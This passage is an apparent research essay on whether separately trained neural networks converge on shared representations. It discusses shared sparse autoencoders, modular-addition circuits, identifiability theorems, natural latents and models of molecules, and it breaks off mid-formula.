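If separate autoencoders make arbitrary choices, training a single one for several models should reveal agreement that matching features afterwards misses. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SharedSAE* with four language models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with one to two billion parameters. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four used the same 32,768 features. On average, the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as a dictionary trained for one model alone.

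In a stricter test, each model chose its features alone. For a given piece of text, each model's encoder picked 128 features, and about 59 were the same in all four models. If the choices were independent, all four would almost never share even one. The 59 shared features explained 72.5% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for all 128. The researchers also listed, for each model, the 50 places in the text where each feature was most active. For a typical feature, the four lists had 31.5 places in common, compared with 13.5 when the dictionaries were trained separately and matched afterwards. Much of the apparent disagreement between models therefore comes from training their dictionaries separately.

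Some of the agreement, though, comes from how the dictionaries are trained. Part of the training objective rewards features chosen for one model if they also help to reconstruct the others. In an earlier, smaller version, removing that reward barely changed how well each model could be reconstructed, but the number of common places fell from 20 to 10. So some dictionaries fit the models about equally well but share much less.

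Ognev and colleagues partly answer this objection. They trained a dictionary on three of the models, then fitted an encoder and decoder for the fourth, using the first three to determine which features were active. The shared features explained 94–96% as much variance in the fourth model as a dictionary trained on that model alone. This is good evidence that the shared features are not just a compromise among the models used to find them. Repeating the experiment with an untrained fourth model would show how much of the result depends on what the fourth model had learned.

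The models differ more in how they use a shared feature. Measures of how clearly a description fitted a feature correlated at about 0.9 between models. Measures of the feature's role correlated less, at 0.52 for processing the input and 0.48 for producing the output. Adding the same feature to each model's activations pushed all four towards the same concept, but affected their fluency somewhat differently.

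Together, these results support a weaker form of feature universality, in which language models trained on similar text can share one dictionary that describes them all well. They do not show that each network has a single correct dictionary and that these dictionaries are the same. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, concepts come in roughly discrete pieces, so the hypothesis requires something closer to the stronger claim. Stable features are the best candidates for such pieces. The rhyming curve looks more like a concept that the networks may share without dividing it into pieces.

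### Two ways to add around a circle

Networks with identical features could still use them in different algorithms. Researchers have studied this most closely in modular addition, where a small network can learn the whole task and its calculations are simple enough to reconstruct. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. For example, if p = 59, the correct output for 40 and 30 is 11.

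Networks often solve this by placing the numbers on circles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), and b becomes (cos wb, sin wb). In the "clock" algorithm, the network multiplies these coordinates to add the two angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. At any one frequency, neighbouring answers on the circle get nearly equal scores, so the network adds up the scores from several frequencies.

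*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes a different solution, which starts from the same circles but averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

This has half the angle that the network needs, or points in exactly the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. Doubling the angle corrects both problems, since two opposite directions become the same when doubled. The score for c is then

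|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The network can double the angle without multiplying anything. Its neurons apply the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the step as a form of numerical integration. If x is the required angle, then

∫ ReLU(cos(x/2 − φ)) cos 2φ dφ = (2/3) cos x

where φ runs over a full circle. Each neuron supplies the value at one φ, and the next layer adds up the neurons with the weights cos 2φ. A few well-spaced neurons give a good approximation.

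The extra factor in the pizza score lets researchers tell the algorithms apart. For example, when p = 59, the numbers a = 0 and b = 29 are almost opposite each other on the circle with k = 1. Their midpoint is close to the centre, so the factor is only about 0.03 and this circle contributes almost nothing. On the circle with k = 2, they are nearly next to each other and the factor is about 1. A pizza network must therefore rely on other frequencies for inputs like these, while a clock network can use k = 1. Two networks can give the same answers and represent the numbers on the same circles, yet differ in which circles they depend on for a particular sum.

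A network's design affects which solution it learns. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, while the pizza algorithm requires only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The pizza algorithm appeared in small transformers whose attention combined the two inputs in fixed proportions.

### One scheme or several?

Modular addition is one example of a group operation, a rule for combining any two elements of a set, such as carrying out one shuffle of a pack of cards after another. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks of different designs on several groups and found a common algorithm. It assigns each element g a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The score for a possible answer c is

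tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the result of combining a and b. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace equals 2 cos w(a + b − c), which is the clock's score up to a constant.

But most groups have several suitable families of matrices. Chughtai and colleagues could describe the full range of circuits that networks learn, but which circuits a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. They called this mixed evidence for universality.

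For modular addition with a prime p, this arbitrariness is less of a problem than it seems. Multiplying every number by k and taking remainders only reorders the numbers, and this relabelling turns a circle with frequency k into one with frequency 1. Nothing in the task favours one frequency over another, so a theory of shared concepts doesn't need to predict which ones a network will use.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) uses this kind of relabelling to argue that clock and pizza networks follow one common scheme. After relabelling, the neurons of a pizza network look almost identical to simple ones. The proposed scheme is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, for example, you can identify a number from 0 to 14 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 3,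 the number must be 8.

A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but the network can approximate the method. A neuron with frequency 15 peaks every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 steps, so if it is strongly active at a, it is also strongly active at a + 4 and a − 4. A group of such neurons narrows the answer to numbers spaced about four apart. Another group narrows it to numbers with a different spacing, and only the correct answer fits all the groups well. The paper finds this pattern in both clock and pizza networks.

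The formulas above make the common scheme plausible, since both algorithms add up terms of the form cos w(a + b − c) and differ only in how they weight them. Whether this counts as one algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. If it covered only the answers, any two networks that always add correctly would count as the same. The approximate remainder scheme is more specific. It rules out a memorised table of sums, for example, and the method that Llama-3.1-8B uses for months, which is to add in base 10 and then convert the result. A network that has learned only modular addition and a language model that has learned ordinary arithmetic from text can therefore solve the same kind of problem in different ways, even though both represent the inputs on a circle.

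## What explains the convergence without a theory of abstraction?

If different training can lead networks to different algorithms, what networks have in common probably also depends partly on their training. Several explanations of convergence are based on training or data and don't use natural latents. Some would leave a theory of abstraction with little to explain, while others assume what the theory is supposed to explain.

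### Tasks, capacity and simplicity

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that push networks towards the same representation:

- **Many tasks.** Each task that a network must perform rules out some representations. Fewer representations work for a hundred tasks than for one, so general-purpose networks have fewer ways to differ. Predicting text counts as many tasks at once.
- **Capacity.** If there is a best representation for some training objective, a large network is more likely to be able to express it. Two small networks may end up with different approximations to it.
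- **Simplicity.** A large network could also fit the same data in many complicated ways. Training favours simple fits, partly because researchers penalise large weights and partly because of how networks learn. Huh and colleagues suppose that this preference gets stronger as networks grow.

Having to perform many tasks constrains what information a network holds more than how it encodes that information. Suppose all of a network's tasks require the latitude and longitude of cities. The network could store these directly, as their sum and difference, or scrambled by any other reversible function, as long as its later layers undo it. Adding more tasks does not rule out the scrambled versions, because the later layers can unscramble the coordinates once and then use them for every task. Only a limit on what the later layers can compute, or a preference for simple computations, would rule them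 out.

The argument from tasks therefore relies on the argument from simplicity, and what counts as simple depends on the network. The clock algorithm, for example, is simple only for a network that can easily multiply activations. There is also less convergence for capacity to explain than there once seemed to be. Gröger and colleagues found that most of the growth of CKA with model size disappears after calibration, though the growth in neighbour overlap remains.

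### One world, seven tasks

Testing the first pressure requires varying the tasks while keeping the world the same. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, did this with small transformers and a world made up of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. The networks learned from lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two numbered cities, and never received the coordinates themselves. The other six tasks involved angles, compass directions, triangle areas, perimeters, whether a point lies inside a figure and whether two line segments cross.

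Networks each trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently. The angle task produced a two-dimensional sheet, the distance task produced threads, and the compass task produced separate clusters. Even two networks trained on the same task could differ substantially, as measured by CKA. A linear map could still recover the cities' coordinates from most of these networks, so they held similar information in different geometries.

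Training on two or three tasks made the representations much more alike, even between networks that had no task in common. The average CKA between such networks levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. In a network trained on all seven tasks, plotting the representations along their directions of greatest variation gave a recognisable map of the world.

The single-task networks also reached high accuracy, so poor performance does not explain why they were less alike. The exception was the line-crossing task, which networks could learn only alongside another task, and Park left it out of the average. All the networks received the same city labels, so the inputs alone cannot explain the increase in similarity, though they might for untrained language models.

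Park calls this only partial evidence for the first pressure, since all the networks had the same design. The tasks were also unusually closely related, because every answer depended only on the coordinates. The experiment shows that varied tasks can produce a common structure when they all depend on the same set of facts. It does not establish whether classifying photographs and predicting text are related in this way.

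Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic by training the seven-task network further. If this training included the distance task, the network tended to place the new cities off its existing map. A linear fit to the old cities then misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when the further training left out distances. Including the invented cities from the start avoided the problem. The cause is unknown, but the result bears on the claim that general learners can acquire abstractions they lack, because it shows that a network with a good map of the world can still store something new outside it.

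### Similarity as co-occurrence

The three pressures do not determine what networks converge to. Huh and colleagues derive one candidate for an idealised world that consists of a sequence of discrete events. Each observation, such as a picture or a word, corresponds to exactly one event and identifies it completely. A contrastive learner, which learns to tell observations that occurred close together from independently drawn ones, scores a pair by the inner product of the two representations. With enough data, and under mild conditions on the world, the best representation satisfies

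⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and c is a constant. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. Suppose that rain and umbrellas each make up 10% of observations, and that 5% of nearby pairs consist of rain followed by an umbrella. Chance would give 1%, so the PMI is log 5, or about 1.6.

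Because pictures and words both correspond one-to-one with events, they have the same co-occurrence probabilities. A learner trained on pictures and a learner trained on words therefore end up with the same kernel. To check this on real data, Huh and colleagues derived a layout of colours from how often they occur together in images, and compared it with layouts from language models. The layouts roughly matched each other and the way people perceive colours. However, colour is a small domain with only a few dimensions.

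The one-to-one assumption fails for most real data. A caption leaves out much of a picture, and no picture conveys exactly what "I believe in the freedom of speech" means. Ramidi and Scharp object, more basically, that Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint in terms of a probability distribution over events, and representations cannot converge to a distribution because it is not a representation. This is a fair criticism of the general hypothesis, but it has less force against the derivation, because two kernels can both match a table of PMI values.

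The formula also has a simple connection to natural latents. Suppose that two observables have an exact natural latent, and that a and b are values of these observables that both reveal the latent's value l. By mediation,

P(a, b) = P(l) P(a | l) P(b | l)

By redundancy, a always comes with l, so P(a | l) = P(a)/P(l), and the same holds for b. Substituting these gives

P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) = 1 / P(l)

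The PMI therefore depends only on the value of the natural latent. If a and b reveal different values, they never occur together. In the example where a coin toss picks animals or tools as the topic of every word, "cat" and "dog" have the same PMI with every word, so the learner gives them the same representation and keeps only the topic. (For the logarithm to be finite, mixed pairs would have to occur occasionally.)

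In this special case, the contrastive learner finds the natural latent. But real observations share many things at once, and a table of pairwise similarities does not separate those things into individual concepts. The PMI result is still compatible with a theory of abstraction, and could be part of one.

### When equal predictions fix the representation

Identifiability theorems show when two models that make the same predictions must also have closely related representations. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove one for models of the form

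p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Most language models have this form. The input x is the text so far, y is the next token, f(x) is the representation in the last hidden layer, and g(y) is a vector for each possible token. For any two answers y₁ and y₂, the denominators cancel and

log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x)] = (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x)

Each pair of answers thus gives one linear measurement of f(x), and two models with the same predictions must agree on all these measurements. If f(x) has M numbers, M independent measurements determine it completely. One model's representation is therefore an invertible linear map of the other's:

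f′(x) = A f(x)

The theorem needs at least M + 1 possible answers that are varied enough to give independent measurements. Language models easily have enough, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and at most a couple of thousand numbers in f(x).

Real networks never agree exactly, so Roeder and colleagues tested how close they come. Among networks trained on small images without labels, linear similarity increased with the amount of data and the width of the network. Four sizes of GPT-2 were much more alike in the last hidden layer than in three earlier ones. This is expected because the theorem covers only the last layer, although strictly it also requires models of equal width.

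Even with exact agreement, the theorem does not guarantee shared geometry. The map A can stretch some directions and shrink others, changing which items are nearest neighbours. It can also replace a gear's speed and temperature with two mixtures of them, so the theorem does not single out the natural concepts.

The larger problem arises when predictions are only nearly equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) proves that two models' representations can be far from linearly related even when their predictions are arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

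This is possible because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely answers. Suppose one model assigns a photograph probabilities of 98% for "truck", 1.5% for "automobile", 0.4% for "ship" and 0.1% for "horse", and a second model swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only about 0.004, but the log ratio of "ship" to "truck", which is one of the measurements that determine the representation, differs between the two models by log 4, or about 1.4.

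In the proof, the models become more and more confident while their representations stay the same. In a simulation of this, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. This correlation is 1 for linearly related representations and 0 for unrelated ones.

Something similar happened when Nielsen and colleagues trained an image classifier twice. In one network, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other, between automobiles and horses. The canonical correlation was 0.55, although the networks performed about equally well. This example is less extreme than the theorem's case, because the networks' predictions were not close (the KL divergence was above 1.1). Each representation also had only two numbers, which left little choice about how to arrange ten classes.

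Nielsen and colleagues also found a stricter way to compare predictions that does guarantee similar representations. It compares the logarithms of the probabilities, including those of unlikely answers. If two models' predictions are within ε by this measure, their representations differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the number of numbers in each representation and a difference of 1 means no similarity. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or 0.0005 for a representation with 1,000 numbers. In small synthetic tests, wider networks made closer predictions by this measure and had more similar representations, which gives some support to the capacity argument.

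As with the translation theorem for natural latents, close agreement on average is not enough.

### What more data can settle

Bayesian learning gives a reason to expect models' predictions to agree. *An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* argues that as the data grow, probability concentrates on the settings of a model's weights that best approximate the true distribution. If one setting gives examples an average log probability 0.01 higher than another does, 1,000 independent examples multiply its odds against the other by about e¹⁰, or 22,000. Sufficiently expressive models can all approximate the true distribution well, so they learn the same function. The paper also proves that models learn distinct representations if they differ in what they can approximate (the "disunion theorem").

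The account leaves two gaps in explaining convergence. First, two sets of weights can compute the same function with different internal representations, and no amount of data favours one over the other. Linear identifiability closes this gap only for the last layer. Second, vision and language models have different inputs and outputs, so they learn different functions, and something else must explain why their representations are similar.

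Two networks can compute the same function with very different hidden representations. For example, a network with two linear layers has output W₂W₁x and hidden representation W₁x. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged but can stretch the hidden representation arbitrarily.

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) studies a deep version of such a network. Most of the solutions that minimise the network's error are not aligned with one another, but the paper proves that stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of data, finds an aligned one. Every pair of layers in two of these networks will learn the same representation up to a rotation, even if the networks differ in width, depth and training data.

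In this idealised model, many representations fit equally well, and the training procedure determines which one the networks share. Real networks are not linear, so the proof does not apply to them directly. If the same mechanism operates in them, though, gradient descent may cause some of the observed convergence, and a learner that works differently need not arrive at the same representation.

### Shared attributes

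In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy trace the agreement to the attributes of the items themselves. A cat might have the attributes "animal", "furry", "small" and "pet". They model a representation as

f(X) = A (Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + η

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes item X has. M(X) is a list of weights, one for each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A turns each attribute into a direction, and η is noise. M(X), A and η can vary between models, but Z(X) is the same for all of them.

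They assume that each item has few attributes, that the directions for different attributes are nearly perpendicular, that no weight is very large or very small, and that the noise is limited. To approximate the similarity of two items, one can then multiply their weights for each attribute they share and add up the products. Items that share many attributes are close together in every good model, so the models agree on which items are near each other.

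Networks need not agree on distances. Suppose two items each have four attributes and share three. In a network that gives every attribute a weight of 0.5, their similarity is 0.75. In one with weights of 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, it is about 0.9 if the unshared attribute has the smallest weight and 0.5 if it has the largest. Such disagreement fits the Aristotelian hypothesis well. You et al. argue that agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods, but their tree score depends heavily on nearest neighbours.

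The three researchers tested each part of the model:

- **Attributes.** They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from a range of models. These features typically matched better across models than the original representations did.
- **Model-specific bias.** Subtracting each model's average representation and rescaling the vectors consistently increased alignment.
- **Noise.** Language models and text embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. The pattern suggested noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise.

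The result for noise is the most distinctive, because the argument from many tasks does not predict it. The result for attributes is harder to interpret, because an autoencoder might increase alignment only by removing noise, and two autoencoders trained on the same network can find different features.

The model defines Z(X) as identical across networks, so it explains how shared attributes lead to similar geometry but not why networks would have the same attributes. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) makes the same kind of assumption explicit by describing a common latent space that generates all observations. It notes that most recent methods for aligning representations or extracting concepts implicitly assume that learning recovers such a space. A theory of natural abstraction would have to explain what is in that space.

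### Shared designs and shared data

Networks might also converge because people build them in similar ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers favour designs that run well on existing hardware and often try to imitate human reasoning. Both habits could make networks similar even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Li and colleagues found evidence that a vision model's design affects convergence. They trained world models whose predictors shared a design but used different frozen vision models, and measured each predictor's neighbour overlap with a reference predictor based on a small DINOv2 model. Over ten rounds of training, the overlap generally rose for the predictors based on SigLIP and MAE, which are transformers like DINOv2, but stayed low for the one based on ResNet, a convolutional network. The same pattern appeared when they used the SigLIP or MAE predictor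 as the reference.

Ability alone does not explain ResNet's lower overlap, so its design may also contribute. ResNet's predictor was much worse at some tasks, but in the maze task it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more than the predictors based on the three larger DINOv2 models, which overlapped strongly with the reference.

The common training objective evidently added some similarity among the transformers, so shared design does not explain all of their convergence either. Overlap between the frozen vision models usually fell when their outputs first entered the predictors, but often rose again as the predictors learned.

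Training data also limits convergence, since models that represent familiar inputs similarly may not do so for new ones. According to Envisioning's encyclopedia-style summary, *platonic representation hypothesis*, Edamadaka and colleagues (2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better models had similar representations of inputs that resembled their training data. On inputs far from that data, most models collapsed to representations that held little information.

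### Rivals of the theory and parts of it

An explanation competes with the theory of natural abstraction if it could fully explain convergence even if there were no natural abstractions. The competitors are shared designs, shared data and the effects of gradient descent. If these fully explain convergence, learners should agree less as they become less alike. That outcome is also compatible with the convergent abstraction hypothesis, that learners share concepts when they face similar data and pressures.

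The explanations based on tasks, co-occurrence and attributes work only if the world has a suitable structure, so they are not rivals in this sense. In Park's experiment, for example, many tasks lead to one map because they all depend on the same set of coordinates. Identifiability and Bayesian concentration are more neutral, because a theory of abstraction could use both without depending on either. Bayesian concentration connects data to predictions, and identifiability connects predictions to representations.

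A proof that networks tend toward simple solutions could supply a step that the theory lacks, and might turn Wentworth and Lorell's informal argument about compression into a theorem about networks. But "simple" would have to mean storing less information, which is not the same as having small weights or computing an easily learned function.

Park's world shows how such an account could work. The training examples for one task, such as measuring distances, can be split at random into two large batches. Someone who knew all the coordinates would learn nothing about one batch's answers from the other's. Either batch would also be enough to reconstruct the map closely, except for changes to the whole map such as rotation. The map is therefore roughly a natural latent, even for a single task.

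On this basis, networks that predict well should encode the coordinates in some form, and most of the single-task networks did. But the theory of natural latents gives no reason to expect different networks to have the same geometry, and the geometry varied widely until the networks had to learn several tasks. The shared information and the shared geometry may therefore need different explanations.

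## Does agreement between models show that their concepts belong to the world?

In Park's experiment, the coordinates of the cities generated every training example, so it was clear what the networks ought to discover. Nobody has a list of the true concepts behind photographs or text. Anyone who thinks that networks have discovered such concepts has to infer it from the networks' agreement, roughly as follows:

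1. Separately trained models represent the same inputs in similar ways, and more so as they become more capable.
2. The best explanation is that the models have picked up structure that exists in the world.
3. Other capable learners of the same world, including humans, will therefore share the models' concepts.

Models do agree, at least on broad categories. This looks like evidence about the world because there seem to be many more ways to be wrong than to be right. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), a 2021 paper on vision models called this the "Anna Karenina scenario", after the first line of Tolstoy's novel, because successful models may all be alike while each unsuccessful one fails in its own way.

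Agreement between models is stronger evidence that they are right when their mistakes vary. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly half the time, independently of each other, and spread their mistakes evenly over ten wrong answers. They agree on the right answer 25% of the time and on a wrong one 2.5% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right about 91% of the time. If all their mistakes are the same wrong answer, they agree on it 25% of the time too, and an agreed answer is no more likely to be right than a single model's answer. Inferring from agreement that the models' concepts belong to the world therefore requires that the models have no common source of error.

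### Sharks, dolphins and squid

Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because they all needed to swim fast and efficiently. Biologists call this convergent evolution. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to concepts. It proposes that learners arrive at the same abstractions when their environments, pressures and goals are similar and the range of possible solutions is limited.

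The shark's shape also depends on its having a spine. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without one, and they look nothing like sharks. Someone who had studied only vertebrates might conclude that water alone determines the shape of a fast predator, and miss the role of the spine. Networks could likewise agree because of something they all share, which researchers would notice only by studying a learner that lacked it.

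The post still expects a lot of agreement, because every physical learner has limited resources and benefits from compression. An exact description of an apple involves around 10²⁵ quantities, but a few, such as its position and momentum, are often enough. Which compressions a learner finds depends on what it has to compress, and the post's predictions about visiting aliens vary accordingly:

| What the aliens have in common with people | Concepts they should share with people |
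|---|---|
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, cause and effect |
| Also a similar scale and similar activities | Solids, liquids, containers, paths, tools, markets |
| Also Earth itself, or data that humans produced | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

Today's language and vision models belong in the last row, so the fact that they have a concept of a chair barely favours the natural abstraction hypothesis over this alternative.

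Some readers of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* doubted that the two hypotheses are different. One argued in a comment that the convergent evolution of wings and the physical laws of flight are part of the same phenomenon, since wings would not exist without those laws. This is partly right, because a pressure to predict well can produce shared concepts only if there is something to predict. But a law can be necessary for a shared solution without determining which solution a learner finds. The laws of flight allow both feathered wings and insect wings, and the laws of hydrodynamics allow both sharks and squid.

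Another commenter replies that the pressures that matter are nearly universal, because any learner needs to predict well and save time and memory. If agents had to share more than these pressures to converge, the commenter says, the claim would be too weak to be interesting. The commenter also expects agents with different senses to share many abstractions and to each have some of their own.

This reply shows that the two sides need to settle how far those two pressures narrow the options. Wentworth and Lorell's informal case for natural latents relies on little besides these pressures. However, a universal pressure to save resources need not select the same solution in every learner, because the same solution can take different amounts of resources in different learners, as with the clock and pizza algorithms. Park's results with single-task networks also suggest that the two pressures determine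 what information a learner keeps much more than how it organises that information.

### Does a concept depend on how one measures similarity?

Commenters also dispute what makes a group of things natural. If concepts are clusters of similar things, they depend on how we measure similarity. For example, computers often describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. On this scale, (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10) are all nearly black and lie very close together. Another common system uses hue, saturation and lightness. There, the same three colours are fully saturated and have hues a third of a circle apart. One commenter argues that natural concepts would require a natural scale, and that learners might agree only because they use similar scales.

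The reply is that natural abstraction research uses information theory to avoid this choice. Mutual information, I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, does not depend on the scale. For any reversible functions f and g,

I(f(X₁); g(X₂)) = I(X₁; X₂)

The conditions of mediation and redundancy have the same property. In the commenter's example, each dot on a plot comes from one of two random sources, and a smooth distortion then bends the plot until no clusters are visible. One can still often tell from a dot's position which source it came from.

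This answers the objection about scales, but natural latents still depend on how one chooses to divide the observations into parts. They also depend on the probabilities of those observations, which come from data that people choose.

### Data that people recorded

People shaped both the photographs that vision models learn from and the text that language models learn from, so the two are not fully independent sources of evidence. People built cameras to record light that human eyes can see, chose what to photograph, and wrote about the same kinds of things. Photographs of cars and sentences about cars share structure that comes partly from cars and partly from people's interest in them. On this view, models converge on the human-scale world as people record it.

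A concept can belong to the world even if models learn it only because people chose data that contains it. If people photograph dogs but not individual atoms, vision models will have a concept of dogs and none of atoms. That fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that different learners will use different parts of a shared set of concepts.

Selection causes more trouble when it creates patterns that don't exist in the world. Suppose that half of all fish are large and half are colourful, independently of each other, and that people photograph a fish only if it is large or colourful. Among the photographed fish, every small one is colourful, but only half of the large ones are. Every network trained on these photographs would learn that size predicts colour, which is true of the photographed fish but not of fish in general. Comparing the networks, however many there were,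 would not reveal that the pattern comes from how people chose which fish to photograph.

Combining photographs with satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would dilute the biases of any one source, and models trained on all of them might converge on something less specific to people. This is a good reply to the example of the fish, since a trawler's catch would show that size and colour are unrelated. It is less effective against biases that all the sources share, because human theories and interests guided the design of every instrument.

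Data from many scales also might not lead to a single representation. Physicists describe light as rays for some purposes and as waves for others. Where rays come to a focus, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, but real light forms fringes that require wave theory to explain. If science as a whole is like this, a capable learner may need several sets of concepts that do not combine neatly. That would be a serious problem for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which proposes a single endpoint. The natural abstraction hypothesis is easier to reconcile with this, provided that different learners find the same sets of concepts.

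Even the temperature of a gas involves a choice of scale, because it is a natural latent only between large, well-separated chunks of the gas. A learner that dealt only with a few neighbouring atoms would not find it. In the theory, temperature is natural for a given division of the gas, so a claim about all capable learners also needs a reason why they would divide the gas that way.

People have nearly identical brains, but a commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that different languages, cultures and academic fields use different abstractions, and considers the strong form of the hypothesis pretty much false for this reason. Some of these differences fit the hypothesis, such as a language having no word for snow. It is harder to explain why people draw boundaries in different places. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. If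 concepts were discrete, two groups might know different concepts but should rarely divide the same range in different places. Colour may be an exception because it varies continuously, which would suggest that the hypothesis holds for some subjects and fails for others.

### What is a shared representation about?

Agreement between models also doesn't settle what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) bases this objection on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and occasionally when the person sees a horse in poor light. The state's causes alone don't justify the interpretation we would like to give, that it represents dogs and the person has mistaken the horse for one. The state could equally well represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light", in which case the person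 has made no mistake.

Similarity scores have the same limitation, because they compare only how models respond to a collection of inputs. If every ship in a collection of photographs is at sea, two vision models may group those photographs identically even though one responds to ships and the other to water. The scores would reflect this difference only if the collection also included photographs of one without the other, such as a ship in dry dock.

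Natural latents do not remove the difficulty. If ships and sea always occur together in the data, then

H(ship | sea) = H(sea | ship) = 0

and the theory treats them as one latent variable under two names. An agreement theorem about that data cannot say which of the two an agent will follow when they come apart.

Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that tie a state's content to its function. They favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, in which a state can acquire content through learning when it reliably helps a system succeed at something. Its content depends on how later parts of the system use the state. Researchers would therefore have to trace how a network uses a representation, as they did for modular addition, and find out which errors make the network fail. This would help with the ships if the task depended on the difference, but a network that only had to sort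 its training photographs would succeed either way.

They also treat the finding by Gröger and colleagues, that much of the measured similarity disappears after calibration, as a practical case of Fodor's problem. The two are better treated separately, because calibration removes similarity that arises by chance in wide networks, whereas ships and sea are truly correlated in the photographs. Even perfect calibration and unlimited photographs of the same kind would not settle the question of content.

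*Reality and Practice* reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of the Platonic representation hypothesis. It accepts that models converge and that kernels are a suitable way to measure this. But a kernel contains only relations between items, and the endpoint that Huh and colleagues derive is a statistic of which observations occur together. Neither requires ideal objects behind the data. The paper instead draws on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the members of a category such as "game" may resemble one another in overlapping ways without all sharing any one feature. On this reading, human practice connects images with words, within physical limits, and the geometry that models share is a snapshot of that changing practice.

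This seems plausible for concepts such as money, and comparing models trained on text from different periods could test it. It is less plausible for the energy of a molecule, which does not change when people talk about molecules differently.

### Models of molecules and materials

Models of matter are therefore a better test than models of photographs and text. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, while others take a string of characters that encodes which atoms are bonded, such as CCO for ethanol. The researchers gave the models up to 50,000 structures from each of several collections and compared their last hidden layers, mainly with a version of CKA that emphasises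 near neighbours.

Models that read characters and models that take atomic positions had noticeably similar representations of small molecules. Their similarity scores were lower than those between models with the same kind of input, but higher than the best scores Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models. Edamadaka and colleagues explain that the representations are similar because the molecules in this collection are close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the pattern of bonds nearly determines where the atoms are.

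The pattern of bonds comes close to being a natural latent here. One can recover it from either the characters or the positions alone (redundancy), and once it is known, the characters add little information about the positions (approximate mediation). The theory would predict that good models of either kind encode the bonds. It would also predict less agreement for molecules that bend into many shapes, because the characters do not specify the shape.

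The better a model predicted the energies of materials, the more its representation also resembled that of the best model, UMA Medium. Shared data may account for part of this trend. UMA Medium and many of the other models were trained on the collection that supplied the test materials, and models trained on the same data were more alike than models with the same design trained on different data. But similarity also rose with performance within families of models, which is harder to explain by shared data.

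One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representation had little in common with those of the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that its solution works only locally, and they point out that a model from the main group does much better on a more varied test. Without that test, their only reason for calling MACE-OFF's solution inferior would be that it was different, and agreement between models could no longer count as evidence of anything.

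The most revealing result comes from unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers gave the models a collection of larger and more complex molecules, most of which were unlike the materials they had trained on, nearly all of them predicted poorly. Yet their representations contained almost the same information. The researchers measured this with information imbalance, which takes each item's nearest neighbour in model A and asks how that neighbour ranks by closeness in model B:

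Δ(A → B) = 2 × (average rank in B) / (number of items)

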